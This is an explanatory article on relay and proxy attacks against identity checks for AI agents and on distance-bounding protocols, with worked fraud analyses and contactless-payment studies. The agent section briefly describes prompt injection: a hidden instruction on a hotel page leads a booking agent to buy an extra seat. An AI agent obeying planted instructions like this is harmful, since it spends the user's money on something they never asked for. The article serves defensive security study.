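# Relay and proxy attacks on identity and provenance checks for autonomous AI agents

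## Relay attacks and what an agent's identity check claims

In a relay attack, an attacker passes an identity check using someone else's answers. The attacker receives a question that only the genuine party can answer, forwards it to that party while the check is still running, and returns the reply. The party that checks is called the verifier, and the party that must show something about itself is called the prover. After a successful relay, the verifier has received correct answers from a genuine prover but credits them to the wrong party. Car thieves open keyless cars this way, by relaying radio signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house. The same weakness matters for AI agents, programs that browse, buy and send messages on people's behalf, because many of the checks a website could use to establish whose agent it is dealing with rely on a signed answer to a question.

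The usual illustration of a relay attack is a chess story that *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine, 2014) traces to the mathematician John Conway in 1976. A little girl plays postal chess against two grandmasters, with the white pieces in one game and the black pieces in the other. She copies each move she receives and posts it to the other opponent as her own. She wins one game or draws both, and she need not know the rules. Both opponents receive a grandmaster's moves and are mistaken only about who chose them.

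*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, by Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio (1987), described the same manoeuvre against an identification scheme by the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. In that scheme the holder of a secret number convinces a verifier that she knows it without revealing it. The verifier asks a random either-or question in each round. An impostor without the secret has a 1/2 chance of passing each round, and so about one chance in a million of passing twenty. Shamir had told the *New York Times* that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and the owners still could not impersonate him. Desmedt and his co-authors imagined a customer paying in a Mafia-owned restaurant while an accomplice across town picks out a diamond. A hidden radio link carries the jeweller's questions to the restaurant's terminal and the customer's answers back. The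 jeweller therefore checks the identity of someone who never entered the shop, and more rounds would not help him because every answer is correct.

Later authors call this mafia fraud. In *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) compared it with the chess trick. Borrowing a phrase from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, they concluded that a system that ignores a person's physical description "is identifying the key rather than the individual". A correct answer shows that somebody who holds the key took part, but not where that person is or who delivered the answer. Bengio and colleagues rejected a simple fix that many people had suggested, making the verifier identify itself too, because the two accomplices can forward the extra questions and answers just as easily.

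### What a nonce stops

An agent would normally answer such a check with a digital signature. It has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The verifier sends a nonce, a random value used only once, as a challenge. The agent signs the nonce with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. Only the private key could have produced a valid signature, and the nonce was newly generated, so the verifier learns that a holder of the private key has just signed it.

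The nonce is meant to defeat replay attacks, in which an attacker records a valid message and reuses it later or elsewhere. A password is open to replay because it is the same at every login. According to the digital identity guidelines of NIST, the US standards institute, a protocol with nonces resists replay because an old message will not contain the new value. Nonces do not stop a relay attacker, who passes the new nonce to the genuine key holder to sign and returns the fresh signature to the verifier. Bengio and colleagues noted that a relay has to happen in real time, and that the answers are useless once the genuine party's session is over.

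Relays also differ from the ordinary man-in-the-middle attack, although Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues, like many others, count relaying as a type of man-in-the-middle attack. In the ordinary attack, two parties mean to talk to each other, and the attacker gets between them to read or alter their messages. In a relay, the two parties may not have intended any contact. The jeweller and the diner had no business with each other; the accomplices started a conversation with each and passed the messages between them unchanged. Encryption and tamper-proofing are the standard defences against eavesdropping and alteration, so they don't stop a pure relay, which needs neither.

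### Connections and attested hardware

Here, an AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks through online services with little supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The operator may be the user, or a company that runs agents for many users.

Agents reach most services over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. When a connection starts, the two ends agree on fresh secret keys, and the server proves its name with a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that a public key belongs to that name. The client can prove its identity in the same way, though browsers seldom do. The current specification is *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),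 which writes the internet's technical standards. TLS protects only a single connection, and an intermediary that decrypts the traffic is the endpoint of one connection and opens another.

Channel binding defends against relay attacks by having the prover sign its answer together with a value unique to the encrypted connection it is using. If an attacker relays the answer over a different connection, the values don't match and the verifier rejects it. NIST gives the example of client-authenticated TLS, in which the client signs earlier messages that are unique to the connection. NIST also accepts a looser method, verifier name binding, which ties the answer to the verifier's domain name. It ranks channel binding higher because an attacker who has obtained a certificate in the verifier's name can get around name binding but not channel binding.

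Other checks examine the program instead of the connection. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel calls its version an enclave. Attestation evidence is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which code runs inside the TEE. It contains a measurement, usually a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code, which the verifier compares with the value it expects. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the checking between a Verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a Relying Party, which uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine.

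Identity checks on agents face both replay and relay attacks, which need separate defences. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a replay problem in open-source software for appraising evidence. The software's reference scheme for TPMs, security chips that sign statements about a machine's state, checked the signature and the measurement but did not check the nonce. An exact copy of an old statement therefore received a favourable verdict in a new session. The same statement failed once the software had a patch and a rule that compares the nonces. The flaw is serious for anyone holding agents to account, because a verdict that is supposed to describe the agent's machine now may describe its state at some earlier time.

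*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against a relay attack that checking the nonce would not stop. The attacker runs a tampered application on one machine and forwards the live request for evidence to a second machine that has not been tampered with. The evidence that comes back is fresh and genuine, but it describes the second machine instead of the one running the tampered application. The defence uses enclaves that can derive the same secret key only when they are on the same machine and carry the same developer's signature. An enclave next to the software that gathers the evidence encrypts the nonce with that key, and the enclave that received the request must decrypt it. If the request went to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. A formal analysis with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks, found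 no run in which relayed evidence passed, assuming the operating system's kernel and the evidence-gathering software stay intact. The median connection took 1,301 milliseconds to set up, compared with under 3 for plain TLS.

### Four claims about an agent

An identity check on an agent may be meant to show that a particular key signed the message, that a particular program is running, that a particular person or organisation is responsible for the agent, or that the action began with a particular human request. Each of these requires different evidence.

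A signature shows which key signed a request. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, each agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, and the agent signs every request. An attacker who signs with a different key will not match the identifier, and one who has copied the agent's certificate but not its private key cannot sign as that agent. But identifying a key is not the same as identifying an agent. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a separate keystore that signs at the agent's request. Shared keys, which cannot identify a single agent, are also common. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the secret strings that programs present to online services.

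Attestation evidence gives limited information about which program is running. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a tampered application can call a legitimate enclave and the enclave's evidence will still be valid, because it covers only the code inside the enclave. Otsuka and colleagues object more broadly that agent credentials authenticate the container but not the content, which includes the model's weights, the system prompt that sets its task, and the intent behind its next step. Even after an agent passes every check, it can read a web page that changes its goals.

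The most explicit demands concern whom an agent acts for. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted it the permissions it needs. They distinguish authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that person may do. The user would grant permissions through a delegation credential, a signed and limited transfer of authority to the agent.

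A valid grant does not establish that the user wanted a particular action. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording human approval, addresses the case in which an action at the end of a chain of agents is no longer connected to the human decision meant to start it. Its threat model includes attackers who plant instructions in web pages and documents that an agent reads, reuse captured credentials in other sessions, or insert invented steps into the chain. The keystore design addresses a similar problem by locking the user's exact prompt into the session before the agent reads any outside source, so that the agent cannot rewrite it afterwards.

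One of these claims can be true while another is false, as in South and colleagues' example of an agent that buys a flight. Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's shopping agent for a ticket to Lisbon under €300. The airline's booking site is the verifier.

If someone has altered the program on the company's server, and the altered program still has access to the company's keystore, the signature on the booking is genuine because it was made with the company's key.

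The evidence may instead show the shopping program the airline expects, but a stranger can run an identical copy on his own machine, and the measurement will match. The airline then identifies the program correctly but is wrong about who is running it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a related attack in which a connection goes to an unintended machine running the same program, with the same measurements.

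Even when the company and the traveller are both genuine and the credential is valid, the agent may come across a hotel page with a hidden instruction to book a second seat. If the agent follows it, the purchase falls within the traveller's permission even though the traveller never asked for it.

The last mismatch may be innocent. The company's agent may have passed the traveller's request to a specialist booking agent, which signs with its own key. A check for the company's key then fails, even though the traveller did ask for this ticket.

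A relay attacker exploits these gaps without forging anything. The attacker obtains an answer that is true of the party giving it, and relies on the verifier to infer more than it proves. The airline records a signature from the company's key as proof that the company sent the booking. The damage depends on what the airline then assumes.

### Honest intermediaries

A verifier that refused every message sent through an intermediary would block much of the internet's ordinary traffic. A virtual private network (VPN) forwards its customers' traffic from its own address. Content delivery networks answer visitors on behalf of websites, often decrypting the connection to do so, and model routers pass prompts from one application to several AI providers. The agent is itself an intermediary, and South and colleagues count it as a benefit that agents can represent people who cannot, or would rather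 not, deal with a service directly.

Inside a company, the chain can be even longer. Otsuka and colleagues describe a call that goes from an orchestrating program through a tool gateway to another service, and note that the original caller's identity is lost at the first point where the TLS connection is decrypted.

Protocol designers have worked on making it safe for a server to use a key held elsewhere. *LURK-T* (2025) splits the server's side of TLS in two, so that the server can make limited use of such a key. A formal analysis found that the split preserves the security properties of ordinary TLS and adds a guarantee of agreement among the three parties.

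Defences against relays differ in how well they tolerate honest intermediaries. Channel binding rejects an answer that has moved from one connection to another, whether a thief or a content delivery network moved it. A signature on the request itself stays valid when the request is forwarded. In the draft scheme that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent signs the method, address, time and a nonce for each request, so a thief who has stolen only the token cannot use it. But the signature also stays valid if a dishonest intermediary forwards the request unaltered.

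## Distance bounding and the attacks it was built to stop

A relay leaves every message intact, so the verifier cannot detect it by inspecting the messages, but can sometimes detect it by timing the replies, because relaying adds delay. In a distance-bounding protocol, the verifier measures this delay and uses it to calculate the prover's maximum possible distance. Cryptographers developed these protocols in response to the mafia fraud that Desmedt and colleagues described in 1987, in which a relay makes an honest diner unknowingly pass an identity check at a jeweller's across town.

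### How a relay passes the Fiat-Shamir check

The Fiat-Shamir scheme relies on the difficulty of finding square roots modulo n, where n is a large number whose two prime factors only the card's issuer knows. The issuer turns the holder's name and description into a number m. Because it knows the factors, it can compute a square root s of m, and s becomes the holder's secret. Each round of the check then has four steps:

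1. The holder picks a random number r and sends its square, t = r² (mod n).
2. The verifier sends back a random bit e, either 0 or 1.
3. The holder sends a = r if e is 0, or a = r × s if e is 1.
4. The verifier checks that a² equals t if e was 0, or t × m if e was 1.

An impostor who does not know s can choose a t that lets them correctly answer a challenge of 0 or a challenge of 1. They cannot prepare for both, because dividing one answer by the other would give s. They therefore have a 1/2 chance of passing each round. The random r also hides s from the verifier.

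In the restaurant fraud, the diner's card produces t and a, the jeweller produces e, and the jeweller's equation holds. The accomplices never learn s, so the proof that the scheme keeps s secret is still correct, but it does not protect the jeweller from this fraud.

A perfect check of a unique physical description would stop the fraud. Desmedt and colleagues argued that it would also make the exchange of numbers unnecessary, since the holder could simply reveal s and nobody who looked different could use it.

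### The timing bound

Brands and Chaum published the first timed defence in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, which they presented in 1993. They were building on an idea of Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt. The verifier starts a clock when it sends a challenge and stops it when the reply arrives. If the whole exchange takes Δt, and the prover needs t_p to process the challenge, then the signals spent Δt − t_p travelling there and back. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d to the prover satisfies

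d ≤ c(Δt − t_p)/2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. An error of 1 nanosecond in the timing therefore shifts the bound by about 15 centimetres. An error of a microsecond shifts it by 150 metres and an error of a millisecond by 150 kilometres, which is why timing over the internet can place a machine only very roughly.

The formula gives an upper limit because a prover can delay its reply to seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. In *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols*, Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2015) point out that, strictly speaking, these protocols detect unexpected delays rather than relays. A fast enough relay over a short enough distance stays within the verifier's allowance and goes undetected.

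The verifier also has to assume a value for the prover's processing time, t_p, because it cannot observe it directly. Suppose it allows 1 microsecond, and an attacker gets the card to answer in half that time. The half microsecond saved can hide 75 metres of distance. Cards without a battery are exposed to this attack because they take both their power and their clock signal from the reader, so a dishonest reader can try to run them faster. Avoine and colleagues therefore recommend very short messages and very light computation in the timed part.

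Timing an ordinary digital signature would not give a useful distance bound. According to Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, a simple radio tag may need several milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation, while a useful distance bound tolerates timing variations of only tens of nanoseconds. Designers therefore put the cryptography before or after the timed exchange and timed only single bits that the prover can return almost instantly.

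Other ways of measuring distance are easier to build but easier to cheat. Sound travels about a million times slower than light, so a verifier could time ultrasound with much simpler electronics. But an attacker could carry the messages by radio, so that they arrive sooner than sound would. If the verifier measures signal strength instead, an attacker can appear closer by transmitting at higher power.

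### The Brands-Chaum protocol

In the signature version of the Brands-Chaum protocol, the prover holds a private signing key and the verifier knows the matching public key. The protocol runs for n rounds:

1. The prover picks n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends a commitment to them. A commitment is a value, such as a hash, that hides the bits for now but prevents the prover from changing them later.
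2. The verifier picks n random challenge bits and sends them one at a time. To each challenge αᵢ the prover immediately replies with βᵢ = αᵢ ⊕ mᵢ. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier times each reply.
3. The prover opens the commitment, revealing its random bits, and signs the full list of challenges and replies.
4. The verifier checks that the revealed bits fit both the commitment and the replies, that the signed list matches what it sent and received, and that every reply arrived in time.

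In mafia fraud, an attacker close to an honest verifier makes an honest, distant prover appear to be nearby. Forwarding each challenge to the prover and waiting for the reply would take too long, so the attacker has to guess something in every round.

The attacker can guess the challenge and send it to the prover early. The guess is right half the time. When it is wrong, the attacker can still work out the correct fast reply, because the guessed challenge and the prover's answer together reveal mᵢ. But the prover later signs the challenge it received, so the verifier detects a bit it never sent. Alternatively, the attacker can guess the reply and forward the real challenge to the prover afterwards. That guess is also right half the time, and a wrong one again conflicts with the signed list. Either way, the attacker's chance of success is 1/2 per round and (1/2)ⁿ over n rounds.

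Avoine and colleagues note that an attacker who answers n single-bit challenges at random and relays everything else succeeds with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so no protocol of this form can reduce the attacker's chance of success below that.

### The Hancke-Kuhn protocol

Hancke and Kuhn wanted a protocol for RFID tags, the cheap radio chips in travel cards and door passes, which cannot easily produce signatures. Their prover and verifier share a secret key K instead:

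1. The verifier sends a nonce. In the fuller version of the protocol, the prover sends one too.
2. Both sides feed the key and the nonces into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They split the 2n bits that come out into two registers of n bits each, R⁰ and R¹.
3. The verifier sends random challenge bits one at a time and times the replies. If the challenge in round i is 0, the prover returns bit i of R⁰. If it is 1, the prover returns bit i of R¹. The prover then destroys the bit it did not send.
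4. The verifier compares the replies with its own copy of the registers and checks the times.

In Hancke and Kuhn's worked example, R⁰ begins 1001 and R¹ begins 0111, so the challenges 0, 1, 0, 0 produce the replies 1, 1, 0, 1. The prover only has to look up one bit per challenge, and the protocol has no signature or other closing message.

The missing closing message makes the attacker's job easier. Suppose the attacker again puts a guessed challenge to the prover ahead of time. With probability 1/2 the guess is right, and the attacker now holds the correct reply. With probability 1/2 it is wrong. The prover has then returned a bit from the other register and destroyed the one the verifier will ask for, so the attacker must guess the reply and is right half the time. Nothing afterwards exposes the wrong challenge. The chance per round is

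1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and over n rounds it is (3/4)ⁿ. The prover's nonce matters here. Without it, an attacker might run the protocol twice with the same verifier nonce, send opposite challenges in the second run, and collect both registers. Hancke and Kuhn's alternative is a tag that refuses to run at twice its normal clock speed, so that there is no time for a second run.

Over 32 rounds, an attacker's chance of success is (1/2)³², or about one in 4.3 billion, against Brands-Chaum and (3/4)³², or about one in 10,000, against Hancke-Kuhn. Hancke-Kuhn would need 78 rounds to match the security of 32 Brands-Chaum rounds. Its rounds need few resources, though, and odds of one in 10,000 may be good enough for a door that refuses further attempts after a few failures.

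Hancke and Kuhn's protocol tolerates noise better than Brands-Chaum. Fast radio pulses are easily corrupted, so Hancke and Kuhn let the verifier accept a prover that gets at least k of n replies right. If noise spoils 1 reply in 100, a verifier that requires 32 correct replies out of 32 rejects a genuine tag about 27% of the time. Allowing two errors cuts this to 0.4% but raises the attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 150. Adding rounds can lower both rates. In Brands-Chaum, a single corrupted bit makes the two sides' lists differ, and the signature check fails unless the prover resends its whole list over a slower, more reliable channel.

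The radio was a bigger obstacle. Hancke and Kuhn estimated that the data channel in a standard contactless card, with a bandwidth of about 300 kilohertz, can resolve distance only to about a kilometre. They proposed ultra-wideband radio, which sends very short pulses and can resolve distance to centimetres.

### Distance fraud

In distance fraud, a dishonest prover acts alone and tries to seem nearer to the verifier than he is. He cannot speed up his signals, but he can send a reply before the challenge reaches him.

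The Brands-Chaum protocol uses a commitment to stop a dishonest prover from sending its replies early. In a simpler version, the prover returns random bits that are independent of the challenges and signs both lists at the end. An outsider still has only a (1/2)ⁿ chance of getting the replies early over n rounds without being caught, but a dishonest prover could send every reply early and always pass. If each reply must instead combine the challenge with a bit the prover has already committed to, a prover that replies early has to guess the challenge, and its chance of success falls to 1/2 per round.

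A dishonest prover in the Hancke-Kuhn protocol knows both registers in advance. In about half the positions the registers hold the same bit, so he can send the correct response before the challenge arrives. In the other half he has to guess. His chance of success is again 3/4 per round, and Avoine and colleagues give (3/4)ⁿ as the success probability over n rounds for each of the two frauds.

Later designers tried to get closer to 1/2 without bringing back the final signature. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues describe a family of protocols in which each reply depends on all the earlier challenges, so one wrong guess can spoil the rounds that follow. Gildas Avoine and Aslan Tchamkerten arranged the replies in a binary tree, which resists both frauds well but can require memory that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues' protocol needs only a third register.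 The dependence on earlier challenges that makes these protocols strong also makes them sensitive to noise, because one corrupted challenge upsets the later replies too. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues therefore include a way to detect the corrupted rounds.

Neither Brands-Chaum nor Hancke-Kuhn stops a distant prover who deliberately helps an accomplice near the verifier, an attack known as terrorist fraud.

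### Distance hijacking

For nearly two decades, researchers judged distance-bounding protocols mainly by how well they resisted mafia fraud, distance fraud and terrorist fraud. *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) showed that a protocol could resist all three and still lead the verifier to conclude that the wrong prover was nearby. In distance hijacking, a distant, dishonest prover exploits a nearby honest prover, who does not cooperate and may not notice.

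Brands-Chaum is weak because the prover signs only after the fast replies, so the verifier has no cryptographic evidence of who sent them until the signature arrives. A dishonest prover outside the building can let an honest employee's card answer every challenge from inside, then block the card's closing message and substitute his own signature on the same list of bits. The commitment opens correctly, the list is accurate, and the signature is valid under the dishonest prover's key, so the verifier concludes that he is in the building.

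A signature made after the exchange shows that the signer knows which bits were exchanged and vouches for them, which anyone who overheard them can do. The verifier assumes that the signer also sent the replies, but the protocol doesn't ensure this.

Cremers and colleagues illustrate the danger with a secure facility whose mainframe accepts wireless logins only from people inside. A thief with a stolen smartcard sits in a van in the car park. He has no accomplice inside, so he can't commit terrorist fraud, but he can use distance hijacking as long as an honest user's card is within range of the mainframe.

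An examination of 19 published protocols found 10 of them vulnerable, including all three tested versions of Brands-Chaum. Hancke-Kuhn was not among the 10. Its fast replies come from a key that the verifier shares with one prover, so another prover's replies are wrong.

Two obvious repairs fail. The first uses exclusive or to mix the prover's name into each fast reply. But the names of the honest and dishonest provers might differ in very few bits, for example if they are employee numbers. If they differ in k bits, the attacker only has to guess and overwrite those bits of the honest prover's replies, and succeeds with probability (1/2)ᵏ.

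The second repair puts the slow steps inside an encrypted connection, such as TLS with certificates on both sides, so that nobody can read or replace the closing message. The fast bits are sent unencrypted because encryption would take too long. The dishonest prover can still cheat by presenting himself to the honest prover as a verifier and to the real verifier as a prover. He has a separate, valid secure connection to each, so he doesn't need to break either one. He forwards the honest prover's commitment to the real verifier, lets the honest prover answer the fast challenges, and signs the result himself.

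Cremers and colleagues recommend two repairs that tie the fast replies to an identity before or while the prover sends them. In explicit linking, each reply combines the challenge with a value computed from both the prover's name and its secret nonce, such as a hash of the two. Changing the name then changes the value unpredictably, so overwriting a few bits no longer works. In implicit linking, the prover includes its name in its initial commitment. Nobody else knows the nonce until the timed exchange is over, so nobody else can commit to it under another name before then. Neither repair adds a message or a cryptographic operation.

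Cremers and colleagues proved with a computer-checked model that the repairs stop the attacks they had found. Some of these attacks did not appear in earlier models, which left out an attacker's ability to overwrite part of a radio message with a stronger signal. The proof for implicit linking also assumes that a verifier cannot mistake its own transmitted bits for replies. If it can, Brands-Chaum is open to distance fraud.

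The proofs also assume that everyone nearby runs the same protocol. Cremers and colleagues constructed a slight variant of Hancke-Kuhn in which the verifier chooses the register contents and sends them to the prover encrypted, which could make sense for tags that are bad at generating random numbers. The variant is safe on its own, but if honest provers use it near a verifier that runs the original, a dishonest prover can pose as a verifier and load an honest prover with the registers he shares with the real verifier. The honest prover then gives the right fast replies on his behalf. The attack works even if the two protocols share no keys, as long as their hardware for the fast exchange is compatible.

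Making the hardware incompatible would solve this, but Cremers and colleagues expected manufacturers to produce only a few designs. As an alternative, they suggested decoy provers, which the verifier controls and places nearby. The verifier would accept only protocols in which a hijacker must reveal most of his secret key to the prover he exploits. If he picks a decoy, the verifier recovers the key and can identify him.

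Hijacking becomes more powerful when several verifiers combine their distance measurements to locate a prover. With three verifiers, for example, a dishonest prover can use one honest prover's distance to the first verifier, another's to the second and a third's to the last. The verifiers then place the dishonest prover where the three circles cross, even though there may be nobody there. One location scheme with a proof of optimal security was open to hijacking because it used Brands-Chaum for the individual measurements. The proof established that some device was at the claimed place, but the scheme relied on Brands-Chaum to establish whose device it was.

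### Relay protection in contactless payment

Contactless bank cards are an obvious target for relays, since a card in a pocket responds to any nearby reader. Mastercard's specifications have included a relay resistance protocol since 2016. The shop's reader sends the card a nonce and measures how long the card takes to return its own. The card also sends the time the exchange should take, and later signs that figure together with the nonces. If the reply is late, the reader tries again, and after three failures it rejects the payment.

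The protocol was slow to come into use. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) reported in *Practical EMV relay protection* that they knew of no commercial reader or customer's card that used it. The available measurements come from test cards.

Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues (2020), in *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, built the first public version of the reader's side of the protocol. The timed exchange took 24.4 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 milliseconds. Light could travel to a point more than 3,600 kilometres away and back in that time, and the standard deviation alone corresponds to over 300 kilometres. The protocol can therefore detect only the time that relay equipment spends receiving, processing and resending the messages, not the distance between a card and a till.

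Boureanu and colleagues found that the protocol works well against any relay that adds more than 10 milliseconds, but fails against one that adds 1 millisecond or less. It is therefore enough against ordinary equipment, since earlier relays built from smartphones had added 36 to 100 milliseconds. They assumed a time limit halfway between the average honest exchange and the average relayed one. If the times follow a normal distribution, this limit misjudges about 1 exchange in 100 when the relay adds 10 milliseconds, and about 4 in 10 when it adds 1. The specialist equipment that thieves use on cars adds only a few microseconds, which no reader could detect when the card's own processing time varies by nearly 2 milliseconds.

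Radu and colleagues got worse results with a test card from the supplier ICC Solutions. They ran 600 tests with several cards, holding them at different angles and at distances from 5 to 31 millimetres, as customers do. The test card's replies took 40 to 53 milliseconds on average, with standard deviations of 13 to 16 milliseconds, and the time varied noticeably with the card's distance from the reader. A reader that allows enough time for a badly held card also allows enough time for a relay to a well-held one, and they succeeded in relaying this card. They acknowledged that other cards' reply times might vary less. Together, the two studies suggest that the protection depends heavily on the make of card and on how the customer holds it.

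Much of the variation comes from timing the exchange at the level of the payment application, after the card's software has handled the message. Radu and colleagues also timed a simple command at the lower level, where card and reader first establish contact. The standard deviation of the reply times was 0.91 microseconds, and the slowest reply took 2.36 microseconds longer than the fastest. They proposed moving the nonce exchange down to this level and including its values in the data that the card signs for the payment. Even 0.91 microseconds corresponds to about 140 metres, so this method too would detect a relay more by the delay its equipment adds than by its distance. The researchers' undated project page, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, reports that Mastercard and the standards body EMVCo have accepted the design and that it is being added to the international standard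 for contactless cards.

Visa proposed a protection that does not use timing, in which the card signs an identifier from the low-level contact. This assumes that an attacker's phone cannot present another card's identifier, but Radu and colleagues showed that a phone with modified system software can.

Timing also stops relay attacks only if the verifier runs the test. The shop's reader does the timing, but the shop is paid whether or not the card is there, and the bank receives no proof that the reader checked. A dishonest shop could skip the test and let relayed payments through. Boureanu and colleagues tested a remedy in which a TPM inside the reader signs the time just before and just after the exchange, and the bank compares the two times itself. A formal analysis confirmed that a dishonest reader could not get around the check, provided the card and the TPM are honest. The signatures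 give the bank evidence that the test took place, but they make the test less precise, raising the average exchange from 24.4 to 40.8 milliseconds and doubling the standard deviation to 4.3 milliseconds.

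## Collusion in distance bounding: terrorist fraud

In terrorist fraud, a distant prover deliberately helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass a check in his name, without enabling her to pass it again alone. *Symbolic analysis of terrorist fraud resistance* (Debant, Delaune and Wiedling, 2019) gives the example of an employee who wants to let a visitor into his office, in a restricted area, once while he is away, but does not want her to be able to come back whenever she likes.

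Collusion is harder to define than the other frauds because no protocol can stop a prover from giving away his key. The verifier cannot tell a nearby accomplice who holds the key from the prover, so every protocol would fail if a definition counted this as an attack. Researchers therefore say that a protocol resists terrorist fraud if the prover cannot help an accomplice in one session without also giving her a lasting ability to impersonate him. They expect him to refuse to help under that condition.

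This makes terrorist fraud difficult even to demonstrate. Vaudenay (2013), in *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds*, points out that one must show that an accomplice passes the check and also prove that what she received does not give away the prover's credentials.

### Helping once with the Hancke-Kuhn registers

Each fast reply in the Hancke-Kuhn protocol is a bit from one of two registers, which both sides derive from their shared key and two nonces with a pseudorandom function. A distant prover can easily help an accomplice beside the verifier pass. The verifier does not time the exchange of nonces, so the accomplice can forward them to the prover, who computes both registers and sends them to her before the fast rounds begin. She then has the right reply to every possible challenge and can answer at once, so she is certain to pass however many rounds there are.

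The pseudorandom function hides the prover's key, so the registers do not reveal it. In the next session the verifier picks a new nonce, which changes the registers, so the old ones are useless.

### Making the registers reveal the key

The usual defence is to take only the first register from the pseudorandom function and to compute the second by combining the first with the key x:

R¹ = R⁰ ⊕ x

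Suppose R⁰ begins 1001 and the key begins 1100, so R¹ begins 0101. An accomplice who receives both registers can XOR them to recover the start of the key (1001 ⊕ 0101 = 1100). If the prover sends her only one register, she has to guess whenever the verifier asks for a bit from the other. An honest session does not reveal the key, because the prover sends only one bit from each pair.

This change exposes honest provers to a new attack. Vaudenay describes an attacker who sits between an honest prover and the verifier and flips one challenge on its way to the prover, so the prover answers from the wrong register. The verifier accepts the answer only if both registers hold the same bit in that position, so the attacker learns that this bit of the key is 0 if the answer is accepted and 1 if it is rejected. The attacker can learn the whole key this way, one bit at a time. The original Hancke-Kuhn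 registers do not have this weakness, since the difference between them changes in every session.

The Swiss-Knife protocol, which Chong Hee Kim and colleagues published in 2008, adds a closing message to stop this. The prover uses the key to compute an authentication code over the whole exchange, and the verifier checks the code before it announces a result. A flipped challenge makes the code wrong, so the session fails whatever the key bit is. Hancke and Kuhn had avoided this kind of closing step.

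Because of noise, the verifier has to tolerate a few wrong replies. Gerhard Hancke observed in 2012 that a dishonest prover could also exploit this tolerance by giving an accomplice slightly damaged registers. Suppose there are 100 rounds, the key has 100 bits, and the verifier allows 10 errors. At 20 positions, the prover flips the bit in one of the two registers. On average the accomplice gets 10 of those 20 replies wrong, so she passes a little more than half the time. When she combines the registers, she gets a key with 20 wrong bits. She does not know which bits are wrong, which leaves about 5 × 10²⁰ possible keys, and she needs the exact key to compute the pseudorandom function. The closing message of the Swiss-Knife protocol does not prevent this attack, because the verifier does not time it and the prover can compute it himself.

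### Published definitions

The accomplice in Hancke's attack leaves with most of the key, so whether it counts as terrorist fraud depends on the definition.

In *Computational and symbolic analysis of distance-bounding protocols*, Toro Pozo (2019) prefers to define terrorist fraud by what the accomplice can do once the prover stops helping. The simplest definition, that a prover commits terrorist fraud if he helps without revealing his key, can treat two protocols differently even when the accomplice gains the same ability in both. If the only way to help is to hand over the key k, the protocol resists terrorist fraud by this definition. If k is then replaced everywhere in the protocol with its hash, h(k), the prover can help by handing over h(k), from which nobody can recover k, so the new protocol fails the definition. In both protocols, the accomplice can impersonate the prover forever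 after he helps her.

The definitions that follow draw this line in different places. Suppose an accomplice always passes with the prover's help and can later pass alone 3 times in 10, using what she has kept. An attacker who never had help would pass 1 time in 10,000.

In 2011, Gildas Avoine, Muhammed Ali Bingöl and colleagues proposed an informal definition in which the prover's help must give the accomplice no further advantage. According to Fischlin and Onete (2013), in *Terrorism in Distance Bounding*, this means the prover may send only data that leaves his key statistically hidden, so that even someone with unlimited computing power could learn nothing about it. The accomplice in the example keeps an advantage, so her case does not count as fraud. Fischlin and Onete consider the definition too weak, because a protocol could satisfy it even though a prover can help someone by revealing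 a few bits of his key, which he may well be willing to do.

Ulrich Dürholz and colleagues, also in 2011, used a simulator, an algorithm that receives everything the accomplice saw and then tries to pass alone. Let p_A be the accomplice's chance of passing with help and p_S the simulator's chance afterwards. The protocol is secure if, for every attack, there is a simulator with

p_S ≥ p_A

In the example, p_S is 0.3 and p_A is 1, so the protocol fails. The condition is very strict, because an attack counts even if the prover gives away part of his key, as long as those bits help the attacker more during the assisted session than later. Fischlin and Onete report that even the Swiss-Knife protocol fails this condition.

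The definition by Dürholz and colleagues also assumes that the prover and accomplice do not communicate during the timed rounds, which Fischlin and Onete call artificial. Their stronger definition allows all contact except a message that travels from the verifier through the accomplice to the prover and back within one round, because the clock can detect only that.

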